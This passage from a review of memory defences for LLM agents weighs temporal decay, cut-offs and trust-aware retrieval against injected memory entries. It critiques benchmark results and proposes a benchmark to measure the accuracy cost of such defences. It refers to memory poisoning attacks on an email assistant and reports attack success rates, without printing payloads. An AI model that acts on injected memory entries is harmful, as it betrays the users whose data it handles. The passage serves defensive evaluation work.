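The median age is that of the entries the query retrieves. An entry a tenth of that age gets a weight of 0.45, and one ten times that age gets 0.28, so a hundredfold difference in age changes the weight by a factor of only 1.6. With a 30-day half-life, a 3-day-old entry would have about 950 times the weight of a 300-day-old one.

The paper's results suggest that stronger decay would have reduced overall accuracy. As the exponent increased, accuracy on updated facts improved and then levelled off, while accuracy on other kinds of question fell. Overall accuracy rose until the exponent reached 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond it. At an exponent of 0.5, the same hundredfold difference in age would change the weight by a factor of 17.

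The large drops in Huang and colleagues' ablation may not be entirely due to decay. An exponent of zero gives every entry the same weight, so there is no decay. They report that moving from zero to 0.1 helped with updated facts and caused mild losses elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the 22.5-point fall on questions about dates and order when they removed temporal weighting. They label this version "without temporal awareness", and the full system also takes time into account when it picks out the key terms in a question. The ablation may have removed this use of time as well.

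### A doubtful result on new delays

Bhandari and colleagues consider decay important for a different reason, which is that it helps the system handle delays it was not tuned for. Their test contains 1,320 questions about four kinds of memory, from passing details to stable facts, asked after five different delays. They treat the medium delay, of 8 to 12 sessions, as new to the system and compare it with a shorter and a longer one:

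gap = accuracy at short delay + accuracy at long delay − 2 × accuracy at medium delay

The gap was +0.108 with decay and +0.019 without it. Bhandari and colleagues interpret a positive gap as good generalisation, but by this formula it means that accuracy at the medium delay was below the average of the other two. By the formula, +0.108 is a dip of 5.4 points, and removing decay would have reduced it to about one point. Their description of the graph fits their interpretation, so the formula may have the wrong sign.

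Even with the sign corrected, the measure seems unreliable. Choosing memories at random gave a gap of +0.071, and a language model with no memory gave +0.181, better than the full system. The test also scored how well each system judged whether a fact was still valid. Bhandari and colleagues' system scored 82.3% with or without decay, and random choice scored 84.1%. It's therefore hard to conclude that decay helped the system handle new delays.

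Their comparison also included a method that gave a language model the retrieved memories, the age of each one, and an explanation that some kinds of fact go out of date faster than others. This raised accuracy from 62.7% to 67.2%, a larger gain than decay produced. Old but correct entries stay in the context window, so the model can still use them, but injected entries stay there too, which is a drawback for security.

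The same system did badly on a benchmark of conflicting facts. On the simpler questions, it scored 7.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer, while three ordinary search methods scored 20.6 to 22.4. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the poor result to decay, which they say hides older facts needed for the task. This is plausible, but they didn't run the benchmark without decay, and Mem0, another memory system, scored only 1.7.

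None of the three studies tested decay with a cut-off, the kind that Sunil and colleagues use for security. A cut-off stops an old fact from reaching the model at all, whereas a lower rank still leaves it some chance, particularly if nothing else matches the question. If questions were spread evenly over facts from the past year, and nothing refreshed those facts, a 30-day limit would remove the evidence for about 92% of the questions. Real users ask more often about recent things, so the loss would be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it.

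### What the benchmarks leave out

LoCoMo is the most common benchmark in this research, but it is a poor test of decay or trust. It never triggered the decay in Nous, and Singh found that the system's method of weighing conflicting evidence also made little difference there. When Singh replaced that method with a rule that keeps the newest value, the rule scored 72.5 on 385 questions judged by a language model, compared with 69.6 for the original method. On word overlap, the rule scored 36.3 and the original 36.8. Most of the questions concern facts that someone stated once or that changed without dispute, so there was little conflicting evidence to weigh.

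Scores can depend more on the scoring method than on the defence. On the full benchmark, the same answers from Nous averaged 60.0 when a language model judged them and 32.5 when scored by word overlap. Singh also cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found errors in about 6.4% of LoCoMo's reference answers and reported that a commonly used judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Errors in the reference answers should largely cancel out when the agent answers the same questions with and without the defence. A lenient judge is a bigger problem because, if a defence removes the evidence and the agent guesses, the judge may accept the guess, so the score would not show the loss.

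Only 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions are about facts that have changed. If two versions of a system disagreed on a quarter of those, as Edogun and colleagues' two systems did on LoCoMo, the smallest detectable difference would be about 11 points. The benchmark could therefore confirm an effect as large as the one Huang and colleagues report, but a defence could lower accuracy on changed facts by several points without being detected.

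### How to measure the cost properly

Singh calls for a benchmark that deliberately asks about outdated facts. To measure the cost of decay and trust together, it would also need old facts that are still true and true facts from untrusted sources. The store could contain these groups, each with realistic dates and sources:

| Entry | Example | Correct response | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
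| Old and still true | An allergy that the user mentioned once, a year ago | Take the allergy into account | Decay |
| Changed, with an update in the store | An old address and a new one | Use the new address | A check that rejects contradictions |
| Changed, with no update in the store | An address from before a move that the user never mentioned | Ask the user to confirm | Having no decay |
| True but from an untrusted source | A delivery date in a courier's email | Give the date and its source | Trust-aware retrieval |
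| Recent and from the user | A preference from last week | Follow the preference | Occasional false alarms |

Bhandari and colleagues already use part of this design in their test. They specify how long each kind of memory stays valid and ask about it after several delays, but they don't vary the source of an entry, which a security test would need to do.

The agent would answer every question with and without the defence, using the same model. Researchers could then turn on decay, trust-aware retrieval and the pattern filter one at a time, then all together. For read-time defences, both versions should use copies of the same store. A write-time defence changes the store, so researchers would need to build several stores with and without it to see how much accuracy varies by chance.

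Evaluations should report the accuracy change for each group separately, because gains on changed facts could otherwise cancel losses on old ones. It would also help to distinguish wrong answers from refusals, since an assistant that sends a parcel to the wrong house does more harm than one that asks for the address again. Counting how often the defence drops an entry that the question needs would reveal losses that happened not to change the answer, as Bhowmik's audit did.

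Detecting a three-point loss would take about 430 questions in each group, or over 2,000 for all five groups, if the defence changed the result on 10% of questions. Edogun and colleagues recommend at least 800 questions on LoCoMo for effects of three points or less.

Researchers should run the attacks on the same stores and settings they use to measure accuracy. Otherwise they could report low attack success with a strict cut-off and high accuracy with a loose one, although no single agent achieves both. Repeating the tests at several half-lives and cut-offs would show how much accuracy the agent loses with each reduction in attack success.

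*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory defences on an email assistant. Most combinations of defence and memory system reduced attack success from as much as 100% to between 0% and 5%, but the loss of performance when nothing was attacking varied widely with the mix of tasks. The paper therefore reports performance separately for tasks that need different capabilities. Developers would have to weight these results by what their own users do.

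Suppose a defence lets an agent complete 95% of the tasks that rely on the user's own statements, but only 10% of those that need a fact from an old email. A user who needs old emails for 10% of their tasks would see a success rate of 86.5%. A user who needs them for 60% would see a rate of 44% and would probably turn the defence off.
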